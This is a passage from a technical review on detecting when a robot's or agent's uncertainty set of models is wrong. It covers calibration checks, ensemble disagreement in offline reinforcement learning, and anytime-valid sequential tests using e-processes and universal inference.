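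When the model is correct, the quantiles on gravel are uniformly distributed. If the true slip chance is 0.9, 90 percent of them are above one half, so the quantile check detects an error that the typicality test cannot. It also detects the robot whose steps are too short, because about 91 percent of its quantiles are below one half. Replacing centimetres with their logarithm doesn't change the quantiles, because it preserves the order of the observations.

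The method also works when predictions depend on the state and on earlier observations. *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics* (2025) explains that any sequence with a known joint distribution can be converted into independent uniform numbers. The robot can therefore pool its steps on gravel and tile in a single test. Images are harder because they have no natural order from low to high. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses models that turn random noise into familiar data, and tests the noise that corresponds to a new input.

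But uniform quantiles do not prove that a model is right. Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, describes them as only a necessary condition for an ideal forecaster. For example, a robot might spend half its steps on rubber, with a slip chance of 0.02, and half on tile, with a slip chance of 0.18. If its model ignores the type of floor and predicts 0.10 everywhere, the pooled quantiles are exactly uniform, yet the model gives the robot no reason to prefer rubber to tile. Meteorologists see the same problem with forecasters who predict the long-run average every day. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), such forecasters pass the check as well as those who make perfect use of current information.

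Random errors can cancel too. The standard example is the "unfocused" forecaster, who mixes the correct forecast with a copy shifted up or down at random. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) notes that this forecaster passes the check, although the forecasts are not ideal for any set of information. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that a check restricted to extreme outcomes exposes the error. For the robot, it would be enough to check rubber and tile separately. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends tracking calibration over time, because opposite errors may cancel in the total. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) makes continuous checking possible with e-values, the building blocks of e-processes.

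### Comparing the model with a rival

The entropy of the true outcome is the same for every model, so it cancels if the monitor subtracts the surprise under a rival predictor $r$:

$$\mathbb E_q\big[-\ln m(x)+\ln r(x)\big]=D(q\,\|\,m)-D(q\,\|\,r).$$

The choice of units also cancels, because changing them shifts an observation's surprise by the same amount under both models. On tile, a rival with the true slip chance of 0.15 has an average surprise 0.070 nats per step lower than the model's, which is exactly the model error. On gravel, where the model is right, any different rival has higher surprise on average.

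Finding a good rival is difficult. A rival that put the slip chance on tile at 0.02 would be even further from the truth than the model, and would lose 0.111 nats per step. Such a loss shows only that the rival is worse than the model, which may still be wrong. A sustained gain is evidence that the model is wrong, since no rival gains on a correct model on average.

For images, researchers have used rival models trained on distorted versions of the familiar data or on millions of unrelated images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images tend to receive higher likelihoods, and corrected for this with an estimate of each image's complexity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem interpret such corrections as comparisons with a rival model, and an ordinary image compressor can serve as the rival. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced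 Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that these methods, like typicality tests, reduce everything a model computes to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods from all parts of a layered model and compares whole batches.

The robot doesn't have to choose a rival model in advance. It can estimate the slip chance from earlier steps, and the estimate will approach the true value on either floor. An e-process can use these estimates and still control false alarms.

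### Surprise as a change of belief

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) count 18 mathematical definitions of surprise in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*. The one used so far is Shannon surprise. Two others depend on how the agent's beliefs change and would trigger different alarms.

Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before an observation, $D(\mu_{n+1}\,\|\,\mu_n)$. For the two-model robot, the first slip has a Bayesian surprise of 0.057 nats. Once the odds favor the 0.10 model by 30 to 1, the Bayesian surprise of another slip is only 0.005 nats, although its Shannon surprise is still 2.32 nats. Wang and colleagues describe this as growing stubbornness, because each new observation changes an agent's beliefs less as it gathers more data. On the wet floor, Bayesian surprise therefore fades even though the robot keeps slipping far more often than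 either model predicts.

Bayes factor surprise measures whether the environment has changed. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, define it as the probability of the new observation under the agent's original prior, divided by its probability under the agent's current belief. They illustrate it with a friend who walks to a café every day and starts arriving earlier because a new bridge has opened. A high ratio suggests that the agent should forget some of what it has learned and start again from its prior. They prove that an ideal Bayesian agent does this if it knows how often changes occur. If the robot were certain that its slip probability was 0.05 and the floor became damp, each slip would have a ratio of $0.075/0.05=1.5$. With a 1 percent chance of a change at each step, the robot would shift about 1.5 percent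 of its belief to a fresh start from its prior.

This can reveal a move from one model in the set to another, but it doesn't help on the wet floor. There the robot comes to believe that the slip probability is 0.10, while its original prior predicted slips with probability 0.075. The ratio for a slip is now about 0.75, so each slip makes a change look less likely. The motor stall is equally improbable under both models, so it has no Bayesian surprise and a Bayes factor of exactly 1, even though its Shannon surprise is 6.9 nats.

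Bayes factor surprise also compares the agent's current belief with a rival, in this case the agent's own prior over the same set of models. A prior that also covers slip chances outside the set can do better. If the robot compared its belief in a slip chance of 0.10 with a prior spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ratio would be 5 for a slip and about 0.56 for a firm step. On the wet floor, the log of the ratio would then average 0.071 per step, so evidence against the 0.10 model would accumulate.

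## Can disagreement among the models reveal an error they share?

Many agents in offline reinforcement learning train several models of the environment, called an ensemble, and measure how much the models' predictions differ for the same state and action. Measuring this disagreement takes little compute and requires no rival model, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models share. The agent calculates the disagreement before the outcome arrives and never compares a prediction with what happened.

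### How agents use disagreement

Two algorithms from 2020 set the pattern. In *MOReL* (2020), the agent trains neural networks $f_1,\dots,f_M$ to predict the next state and computes the largest distance between any two predictions,

$$\text{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\ \lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert .$$

If the disagreement among the models exceeds a threshold, the agent treats the state-action pair as unknown. Any simulated run that reaches an unknown pair then moves to a state called HALT, which it cannot leave and which carries a large negative reward (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The learned policy therefore avoids such pairs.

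The other algorithm, *MOPO* (2020), subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight the designer chooses, and $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts. This $u$ does not strictly measure disagreement, since five identical models could all predict a large standard deviation. Disagreement has since become the usual choice for $u$, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes such penalties in terms of disagreement.

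The penalty is meant to make the agent's estimate of its own performance a lower bound on its real performance, which requires $u$ to be at least as large as the model's true error. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), practitioners use ensemble heuristics in place of this upper bound. The guarantee therefore depends on the models disagreeing wherever they are wrong.

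### Spread, shared bias and noise

Suppose the robot has five models, all trained on test walks over a dry floor, and they predict slip chances of 0.072, 0.074, 0.075, 0.076 and 0.078. The average is 0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.002, so the models agree closely. On the wet floor, where the true slip chance is 0.30, all five predictions are too low by more than 0.22.

The squared error of an ensemble has three parts. Let $f_i$ be the prediction of model $i$, $\bar f$ the average of the $M$ predictions, $f^*$ the true average outcome, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the outcome $y$ around $f^*$. Then

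$$\frac1M\sum_{i}\mathbb E\big[(y-f_i)^2\big]=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2}_{\text{spread}}+\underbrace{(\bar f-f^*)^2}_{\text{shared bias, squared}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}.$$

For the robot, $y$ is 1 for a slip and 0 for a firm step. The spread is 0.000004, the squared bias is 0.0506 and the noise is $0.30\times0.70=0.21$. Disagreement measures only the spread, which is less than 0.01% of the error that better models could remove.

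If the robot slips on 300 of 1,000 steps but doesn't retrain its models, their disagreement is still 0.002. Retraining helps only if the models can represent what happened. If none of them can predict a slip chance above 0.10, retraining will move them all towards 0.10 and they will agree even more closely, just as Bayesian belief concentrates on the model nearest the truth when every model is wrong.

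Disagreement can also be high when nothing is wrong. Two models with slip chances of 0.05 and 0.10 disagree far more than these five, but if the floor's true slip chance is 0.07, it lies between them. If the ensemble stands for the uncertainty set, disagreement measures how wide the set is, but the set is misspecified only if the truth lies outside it.

### Why models make the same mistake

The robot's five models all learned from data collected on the same dry floor. Designers often train each model on a different random resample of the data to make the ensemble more varied, but here every resample would contain only steps on that dry floor.

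Kato, Tax and Loog (2022) point out in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* that ensembles usually combine models of the same class, so disagreement among them doesn't measure the error of the class itself. Their example is a car at a fork in the road. The right prediction has two peaks, one for each branch, but a Gaussian has only one, so the fitted model steers the car between the branches. Training more Gaussian models would produce the same prediction again.

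Models can share an error even when their family contains the true function. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) emphasises regularisation as a cause. Regularisation covers training techniques that keep a network from fitting all the noise in its data. These techniques favour smooth functions, so if the true function has sharp bends, all the networks will flatten them.

The models may also all lack the same input. None of the robot's models receives a measurement of wetness, so none can distinguish a wet floor from a dry one. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built a grid world in which expert agents take shortcuts across a frozen lake. One patch of the lake is unsafe, and the experts can always see it, but the model that learns to imitate them sees it only half the time. When the patch is hidden, the model can cross it by copying the experts. The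 demonstrations contain no accidents, so nothing in them would lead other models trained with the same view to disagree.

### How large the shared error can be

Jiménez and colleagues measured variance and bias separately, using a known function with one input. The function was hard to learn at low inputs, where the data had little noise, and simple at high inputs, where the data were noisy. They trained ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights, a method known as a deep ensemble. With 100 data points, the average variance across the networks was 0.007 and the average bias was 0.147. With 500 points, the figures were 0.004 and 0.100. Squaring the bias puts it in the same units as the variance and gives about 0.022 and 0.010, roughly three times the variance in each case. The comparison is rough because the variance estimates differed a lot between runs.

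The ensemble also underestimated the spread, because its networks were all trained on the same dataset and differed only through randomness in training. A different dataset would have changed them too. When Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets, the total variance was 0.041 with 100 points and 0.013 with 500. Resampling a single dataset did not recover all of this variance.

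Each network predicted a variance as well as an average, and in the hard region on the left, the networks' bias increased the variance they predicted. If a network's average is wrong, the best-fitting variance is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the average. The robot in the earlier example, whose steps were shorter than predicted, could have ended up with a model that predicts too much noise for the same reason. A shared bias can therefore produce both low disagreement and ordinary surprise. The bias would raise the penalty in MOPO, which uses the predicted standard deviation, but only if the error was already present in the training data.

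Johnson and colleagues used real images that had each been labelled by more than 50 people, so the shares of their answers gave a good estimate of the true probabilities. The variance among the predictions of eight networks was 0.014, while the ensemble's squared error was 0.053. When the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image, the squared error rose to 0.148 but the variance remained 0.014.

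Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that disagreement depends more on how the networks are trained than on what information they lack. In one experiment, a hidden coin toss set the chance of a positive outcome to either 0.1 or 0.9 in a region that the observations never covered. The networks trained on many such problems, so their best prediction was 0.5, which is always off by 0.4. Knowing the result of the toss would have reduced uncertainty about the outcome by 0.368 nats. Disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 by the end, because all eight had learned to predict 0.5.

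Young also studied the opposite case, linear models with 60 parameters and only 20 data points. Countless settings of the parameters fit such data perfectly, and training ends at one that depends on the random starting point. If the starting values have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance of the predictions for an input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2,$$

where $P_Nx$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions the training data do not cover. Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the variance, although the data and the true uncertainty about the outcome are unchanged. For an input that the data cover completely, $P_Nx$ is zero and the models agree whatever the value of $\alpha$. Ensembles of 256 models matched this formula closely.

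 For an input that the data cover completely, $P_Nx$ is zero and the models agree whatever the value of $\alpha$.

Real ensembles fall between these two cases, and Young's experiments are small. Still, they cast doubt on the advice of Jiménez and colleagues to treat such uncertainty estimates as lower bounds. With a large enough $\alpha$, disagreement can exceed the true uncertainty by any factor.

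### What disagreement does detect

Young's formula also suggests that disagreement is useful for ranking inputs by how unfamiliar they are. For a fixed $\alpha$, the variance grows with the part of an input that the training data do not cover, although its absolute size means little.

Experiments with images support this. In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested whether uncertainty measures could pick out photographs of house numbers. With a deep ensemble, a house number received a higher uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 image in about 93 percent of random pairs. The density models described earlier assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the images they had trained on. However, house numbers look different from CIFAR-10 images such as trucks, whereas the robot's sensors may give the same readings for a wet floor as for a dry one.

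Disagreement can also predict some errors on familiar kinds of question. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and compared their average answers with real survey results. An estimate counted as invalid if it was off by more than ten percentage points. For estimates of the difference between two countries, when an invalid estimate was paired with a valid one, the invalid one had higher disagreement in 87 percent of pairs. For estimates about a single country, the figure was 71 percent. Chance would give 50 percent in both cases.

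The difference arises because the models share much of their error. Zerhoudi found that 58 percent of the error variance was common to all six models, and that about two thirds of this common part was the same in every country. Subtracting one country's estimate from another's cancels the part that is the same in every country. To check this, Zerhoudi used seven countries to estimate the common error for each question, then subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, but the disagreement did not change, because subtracting the same number from every model's answer does not change the differences between them.

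Even for differences between countries, low disagreement did not guarantee accuracy. Sending the 20 percent of comparisons with the most disagreement to human respondents would have reduced the share of invalid estimates among the rest from 63.7 to 54.8 percent. These percentages exclude the 48 percent of comparisons for which the survey data were too imprecise to determine whether the estimate was valid.

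If a robot's models underestimated the slip chance equally on two floors, the errors could cancel when the robot compared those floors to choose between them. The errors would not cancel in a choice between floor and carpet, because water makes the floor more slippery and leaves the carpet unchanged. Cancellation also would not restore the pessimistic guarantee, which concerns the level of performance on the chosen route.

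### Learning from observed errors

An agent can instead train a second model to predict the first one's errors. This is the idea of DEUP, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. The agent records the first model's error on outcomes it did not train on, and fits an error predictor $e(x)$ to these records. It then subtracts an estimate $a(x)$ of the noise:

$$u(x)=e(x)-a(x).$$

Unlike disagreement, $u$ includes the shared bias. If the agent measures error as surprise, $u$ estimates the divergence between the true distribution and the model's.

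As in tests of surprise, the noise estimate matters because the robot's squared error is about 0.26 on the wet floor, where its models are wrong, and 0.25 on gravel, where its model is right. Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating the noise from repeated outcomes for the same input, or setting $a$ to zero if noise varies little between inputs.

In an image experiment, DEUP's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual errors on house numbers, compared with 0.381 for the deep ensemble. The gain was modest, and DEUP was no better at telling house numbers from familiar images. One of DEUP's inputs was another model's variance, so a measure of spread can still help to predict error when real errors determine its weight. The error predictor can also fail in conditions it has not seen. If it has learned only from errors on dry floors, it will predict dry-floor errors on a wet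 floor until it learns from new outcomes.

Johnson and colleagues avoid the need for a separate noise estimate by using pairs of outcomes. Suppose the robot takes two steps under the same conditions, with independent outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$. If its model predicts a slip chance of $p$ and the true chance is $p^*$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[(y_1-p)(y_2-p)\big]=(p^*-p)^2.$$

The noise cancels because it is independent in the two steps, so the average product equals the squared bias of the ensemble's average prediction, which is zero on gravel and 0.0506 on the wet floor.

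Johnson and colleagues also train models to predict both outcomes together. If a model already predicts the true probability, seeing the first outcome should not change its prediction of the second. If half of the floors in the training data were wet, with a slip chance of 0.30, and half were dry, with a chance of 0.05, a model that could not detect water would predict 0.175. After one slip, it should raise its prediction for the next step on the same floor to about 0.26, and the size of that increase indicates how much information the model lacks. On the two image tasks, the better of their two pair-trained models estimated its squared error at 0.054 and 0.153, when the actual values were 0.052 and 0.150. In the frozen-lake world, when the patch was hidden, the method rejected possibly unsafe shortcuts and chose a safe path.

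A robot may never meet the same conditions twice, so pairs are not always available. Disagreement among the models can stop the robot before its first step onto a strange surface, while a check against outcomes has to wait until the robot has acted. If its sensors cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, the robot has to slip before it has any evidence that its models are wrong.

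## How can a whole set of models be tested after every observation?

The monitor should raise an alarm as soon as the robot's slips justify it, so it must check the evidence after every step. The slip-counting monitor checked only once, at step 20. Simply repeating such a check after each step exceeds the limit on false alarms.

Suppose the monitor computes an ordinary p-value after every step and raises an alarm if it is 0.01 or less. The p-value is the probability of at least as many slips as have occurred so far if the slip chance is 0.10. For any one step chosen in advance, the risk of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. But slips on both of the first two steps give a p-value of exactly 0.01, so the probability of a false alarm has already reached 1 percent by step 2. Three slips in the first five steps also trigger an alarm, as do four in the first nine. If the slip chance really is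 0.10, the probability of at least one alarm within the first 20 steps is about 2.9 percent.

The chance of a false alarm keeps rising in longer runs. The number of slips fluctuates around its expected value and eventually differs from it by more than any fixed number of standard deviations, so a false alarm is certain if the run goes on long enough. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, trace the problem to the sample size. A test for $n$ observations is valid if $n$ was fixed beforehand, but here the stopping time depends on the data. One could divide the 1 percent among the checks, but in a run of 1,000 steps each check would get only 0.001 percent. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring checks use almost the same data.

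### A bet against one model

A better method treats the test as a gamble. A gambler who doubts the model with a slip chance of 0.10 starts with one unit of money and bets on every step at the odds the model implies. If the gambler thinks the slip chance is 0.30, the natural bet multiplies the money by $0.30/0.10=3$ after a slip and by $0.70/0.90\approx0.78$ after a firm step. If the model is right, the average multiplier is $0.10\times3+0.90\times(0.70/0.90)=1$, so the gambler cannot expect to gain.

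More generally, the gambler announces a probability $r_t(x)$ for each possible outcome $x$ before step $t$, and may use everything observed so far to choose it. After $n$ steps, the gambler's wealth against a model $P$ is

$$M_n(P)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{r_t(x_t)}{P(x_t)}=\frac{B_n}{L_n(P)},$$

where $B_n$ is the product of the probabilities that the gambler gave to what happened and $L_n(P)$ is the likelihood of the model. The logarithm of the wealth is the model's total surprise minus the gambler's. This is the comparison with a rival model again, and it now gets an alarm threshold.

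The threshold comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939:

$$\Pr\nolimits_P\big(M_n(P)\ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\big)\ \le\ \alpha.$$

To see why the bound holds, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching $1/\alpha$. No stopping rule turns a fair game into a favourable one, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching $1/\alpha$ were greater than $\alpha$, those runs alone would push the average above 1. With $\alpha=0.01$, the monitor can check the wealth after every step for as long as the robot operates and raise an alarm when it reaches 100. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1 percent.

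*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) adds three points that matter for a robot. The guarantee still holds when the agent chooses the situations in which it makes its observations, because the bet is fair in each situation separately. The real false-alarm probability is often below $\alpha$, because the wealth tends to jump past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. An alarm shows only that the gambler predicted better than the model, not whether the cause was water, a worn wheel or something else.

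### A bet against the whole set

To test the whole uncertainty set, the gambler plays against all of its models at once and reports only the smallest fortune:

$$E_n=\min_{P\in\mathcal P} M_n(P).$$

The smallest of the fortunes won against the individual models, $E_n$, is an e-process. If some model in the set is true, $E_n$ can never exceed the fortune won against that model, whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. The expected value of $E_n$ is therefore also at most 1, and an alarm at $E_n\ge1/\alpha$ has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$ under every model in the set. The monitor raises this alarm only when the fortune won against every model is at least $1/\alpha$. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) reports that for every e-process there is a smallest-fortune process at least as large, provided the gambler may bet differently against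 different models, so no other form of e-process is better.

In the simplest version the gambler announces the same probabilities against every model. The smallest fortune is then the one against the model with the highest likelihood, which gives

$$E_n=\frac{B_n}{\max_{P\in\mathcal P}L_n(P)}.$$

Wasserman and colleagues introduced this method in *Universal Inference* (2019). It divides the probability that a predictor, updated after each observation, assigned to the data by the highest likelihood that any model in the set gives the same data. The method works for any set whose models give probabilities to the observations. If the models don't give probabilities, a monitor has to base its bets on something else, such as the ranks of prediction errors.

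The two halves of the fraction must be treated differently. If both use hindsight, the numerator is too large. After one slip, the best-fitting slip chance is 1, and the ratio to the 0.10 model is 10. After one firm step, the best-fitting slip chance is 0, and the ratio is 1.11. The expected value under the 0.10 model is $0.1\times10+0.9\times1.11=2$, so the game favours the gambler from the first step. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that predictors fitted in hindsight fail in general, even after their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, because the scaling depends on the final length of the run. If both halves average over models instead, the denominator is too small. The limit on false alarms then holds only on average over the prior, the same defect that kept the Bayesian predictive check from being a proper alarm.

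### The robot's alarm

For two outcomes, a standard choice of predictor is the one named after Krichevsky and Trofimov. After $k$ slips in $n$ steps, it puts the chance of a slip on the next step at

$$r_{n+1}(\text{slip})=\frac{k+\tfrac12}{n+1},$$

as if it had already seen half a slip and half a firm step. It starts at 0.5 and soon follows the observed frequency. Its product over a whole run depends only on the number of slips and not on their order.

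On the wet floor, with six slips in 20 steps, this product is about $8.7\times10^{-7}$. The highest likelihood in the set is about $2.3\times10^{-7}$, for a slip probability of 0.10, so $E_{20}$ is 3.8, which is weak evidence. Even a gambler who bet on 0.30 from the start would hold only about 22 units, the likelihood ratio found earlier, which is also well short of 100. With 12 slips in 40 steps, $E_n$ is just under 60, and with 15 in 50 it is about 240.

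If slips keep arriving at exactly their expected frequency, $E_n$ passes 100 at step 44. The arithmetic is short. For a slip frequency of 0.30, the logarithm of $E_n$ is close to

$$0.154\,n-\tfrac12\ln\frac{\pi n}{2}.$$

The first term is the distance to the set times the number of steps, and the second is the penalty for having to learn the slip chance. At $n=44$ they are 6.76 and 2.12, which leaves 4.64, just above $\ln100\approx4.61$. At $n=43$ the result is 4.50, which is below that threshold. Without the learning penalty, the alarm would come at step 30. In real runs, the alarm time varies around step 44 with a standard deviation of roughly 25 steps. A single slip can change $E_n$ a lot, since 13 slips in 44 steps give about 79 and 14 give more than 300.

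This test is slower than one of fixed length. At step 20, $E_n$ reaches 100 only if the robot has slipped at least nine times, whereas the earlier rule needed six slips. Koning and van Meer give a similar comparison for 100 normally distributed observations whose mean has shifted by 0.3 standard deviations. A fixed-length test has a 91 percent chance of detecting the shift. A likelihood-ratio bet has a 79 percent chance of detecting it within 100 observations if the bet is set using the true size of the shift, and a 47 percent chance if the size has to be estimated from the observations.

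They also show that a fixed-length test can stop early without raising its false-alarm probability. After each observation, the monitor computes the probability, under the model and given the observations so far, that the full test will reject the model. For the rule of six slips in 20 steps, this probability reaches 1 at the sixth slip, so the robot can raise the alarm then, and the false-alarm probability is still 0.011. But the designer has to choose the length beforehand. If the robot has slipped only five times by step 20, the test ends without an alarm, and none of its allowed false-alarm probability is left for testing at step 21. An e-process has no planned end, so it suits a robot that may operate for months.

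*On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025) calls extreme conservativeness a pervasive limitation of universal inference and its derivatives, but Ramdas and Wang's monograph *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports work in which the confidence sets were wider than standard ones by a factor smaller than 2. Computation can be a bigger obstacle. The robot finds its best slip chance by inspection, but for a set of neural networks the monitor would have to search for the highest likelihood after every observation. An incomplete search makes the denominator too small, which can raise the probability of a false alarm above $\alpha$. Using an upper bound on the highest likelihood keeps that probability within $\alpha$ but delays the alarm.

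### No monitor can average less than 30 steps

A cleverer bet could save some of the 14 steps that learning costs, but not the first 30. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that if observations are independent and a monitor is certain to raise an alarm eventually when the truth is $P^*$, then

$$\mathbb E_{P^*}[\tau]\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{d(P^*,\mathcal P)}.$$

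For the robot, this is $4.61/0.154\approx30$ steps.

Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, outlines the proof. For any model $P$ in the set, the monitor raises an alarm with probability 1 under the true distribution $P^*$ and with some probability $a\le\alpha$ under $P$. The divergence between these two distributions of its output, alarm or no alarm, is $\ln(1/a)$, which is at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$. The monitor computes its output from the observations up to the alarm, and processing data can never increase a divergence, so the divergence between the two distributions of those observations must also be at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$. Because the observations are independent, each contributes $D(P^*\|P)$, and the total is the average number of observations times that amount. This gives $\mathbb E_{P^*}[\tau]\,D(P^*\|P)\ge\ln(1/\alpha)$ for every model in the set,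 and the nearest model gives the strongest bound.

The rule of six slips in 20 steps doesn't contradict this, because it isn't certain to raise an alarm. It misses the wet floor 42 percent of the time.

A stricter limit on false alarms raises the bound. Each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ adds 2.30 to the numerator, or 15 steps on the wet floor. Widening the set can raise it more. If the designers had extended the interval to 0.20, the bound at $\alpha=0.01$ would be about 163 steps.

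Shekhar proves that, for universal inference, the ratio of the mean time to an alarm to the bound tends to 1 as $\alpha$ goes to 0, if there are finitely many possible outcomes, the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the set is compact and convex. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, as an interval of slip chances does.) At ordinary values of $\alpha$, the test is still noticeably slower than the bound. At 0.01, the robot's typical 44 steps are 1.5 times the bound. At one in a million, the alarm comes near step 107, and the bound is 90.

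For richer observations, such as sensor readings, Shekhar proposes a second test. Before each observation, the monitor uses past data to choose a function $f$ that tends to be high on what really happens and low under every model in the set. It then multiplies its wealth by

$$\frac{e^{f(x)}}{\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_P\big[e^{f(X)}\big]}.$$

The denominator ensures that the expected multiplier is at most 1 under every model. If the data are again independent, and the functions and the set meet further conditions, this test also reaches the bound as $\alpha$ goes to 0.

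### When the distance misleads

A test may be unable to detect the error even when the distance to the set is positive. *The optimal betting wealth growth rate* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) determines how fast wealth can grow against an arbitrary set when the data are independent draws from one distribution. The best rate can be lower than the distance, and in one of the paper's examples it is zero although the distance is positive.

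A robot could have this problem if its set were too rich. For example, the set might contain every model in which the length of a slide takes one of finitely many values, while real slides can have any length. Each of these models gives probability zero to almost everything that happens, so the distance is infinite. Yet some model in the set lists a billion values spread just like the real lengths, and no test on a short run can distinguish it from the truth. Longer runs don't solve the problem, because the set always contains a model with a longer list.

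The two rates agree if the set is weakly compact, which roughly means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its models and that no sequence of its models moves probability off to infinity. A closed interval of slip chances is weakly compact, for example. *Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact P against P^c* (2026) shows that, for any weakly compact set, a single test can detect every distribution outside the set with probability 1.

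Small errors still take a very long time to detect. For a true slip chance of 0.11, the distance $d$ is 0.00054 nats per step, so the bound is about 8,500 steps, and the Krichevsky-Trofimov bet takes around 18,000. Agrawal and colleagues show that part of this extra time is unavoidable. If a test has to work at every distance, its mean detection time must grow at least like $\frac1d\ln\ln\frac1d$, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $1/d$, along some sequence of true distributions approaching the set.

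### Bets that a changing model defeats

All of these calculations treat the slips as independent. Suppose instead that the true slip chance is 0.5 after a slip, when the robot is off balance, and 0.1 after a firm step, and that the uncertainty set contains slip chances from 0.10 to 0.50. Every step's slip chance is then in the set, so on the step-by-step reading the set contains the truth, and a valid monitor will reject it with probability at most $\alpha$. On the fixed-model reading the set is wrong, because no single slip chance produces such clusters of slips.

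In the long run, this robot slips on one step in six, so the best fixed slip chance is $1/6$. The distance to the fixed-model set is

$$\tfrac16\,D(0.5\,\|\,\tfrac16)+\tfrac56\,D(0.1\,\|\,\tfrac16)\approx0.064\ \text{nats per step},$$

where $D(a\,\|\,b)$ compares slip chances $a$ and $b$. Dividing $\ln100$ by this gives about 72 steps to leading order. A predictor that has to learn both slip chances needs roughly 150.

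The predictor must use the previous step to achieve this, because one that only counts slips would converge to $1/6$ and gain no evidence against the models. Ramdas and colleagues use a predictor that keeps separate Krichevsky-Trofimov counts for what follows a slip and what follows a firm step. But if the robot alternated between two slips and two firm steps, slips would follow each outcome half the time, so this predictor would give a slip probability near $1/2$ at every step and miss the pattern. They suggest averaging e-processes whose predictors use different numbers of previous steps, since an average of e-processes is still an e-process.

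Whether a betting test can detect the clusters also depends on the guarantee it gives under the models in the set. Shekhar's second test uses a test supermartingale, a wealth process whose expected next value, given everything so far, never exceeds its current value under any model in the set. Universal inference gives a weaker guarantee. Under every model in the set, its expected wealth is at most 1 at any stopping time, but its expected next value can exceed its current value. A process with this weaker guarantee is usually called an "e-process", though Polson and colleagues use that term only for supermartingales.

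Ramdas and colleagues prove that this difference can determine whether a test has any power. They call a set of processes fork-convex if it contains every process made by following one member up to some step and then switching to another. The switch may depend on the past. Their key lemma shows that a supermartingale under two models is also a supermartingale under every such switch between them, because one of the two models applies at each step and the wealth is not expected to grow under either. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of switches. A supermartingale test that is valid for the fixed-model set is therefore also valid for the step-by-step set, and has no power against any process in that set.

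For the robot with clustered slips, every supermartingale bet against the interval from 0.10 to 0.50 is powerless, while universal inference succeeds. The extreme case is the set of all fixed slip chances between 0 and 1. Switching among these chances can produce any sequence, so the wealth of a supermartingale test can never grow. Yet if slips and firm steps strictly alternate, a universal-inference bet on that pattern doubles its wealth with every step on average. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) reports the same contrast for a large family of probability densities that includes the bell curve.

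Ram and Ramdas qualify the result. Supermartingales can do as well as any e-process when the data are independent draws from one distribution, provided they bet on blocks of observations instead of single ones. Betting on blocks also helps detect clustered slips. Suppose the robot divides its run into blocks of three steps and looks at those with exactly two slips. The two slips are adjacent in two thirds of these blocks under any fixed slip chance, but in ten out of eleven for the robot whose slips cluster. A bet on adjacent slips is therefore fair under every fixed model and gains slowly under the true process. The lemma does not rule out this bet because it lets the model switch only between bets, which now means between blocks and not inside them.

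### Which reading to test

The right reading depends on what the agent does with its models. Ramdas and colleagues note that fork-convexity is closely related to rectangularity, the property that gives robust planning the same worst-case value on both readings. This suggests, though neither line of work states it as a theorem, that a pessimistic policy computed for a rectangular set keeps its guarantee when the slips are clustered, even though the fixed-model test correctly rejects the set. The guarantee would hold because the worst-case opponent could have chosen the slip chance at each real step. Over 20 steps on the floor, the guarantee caps the average loss at ten points, and the robot with clustered slips loses a little over three.

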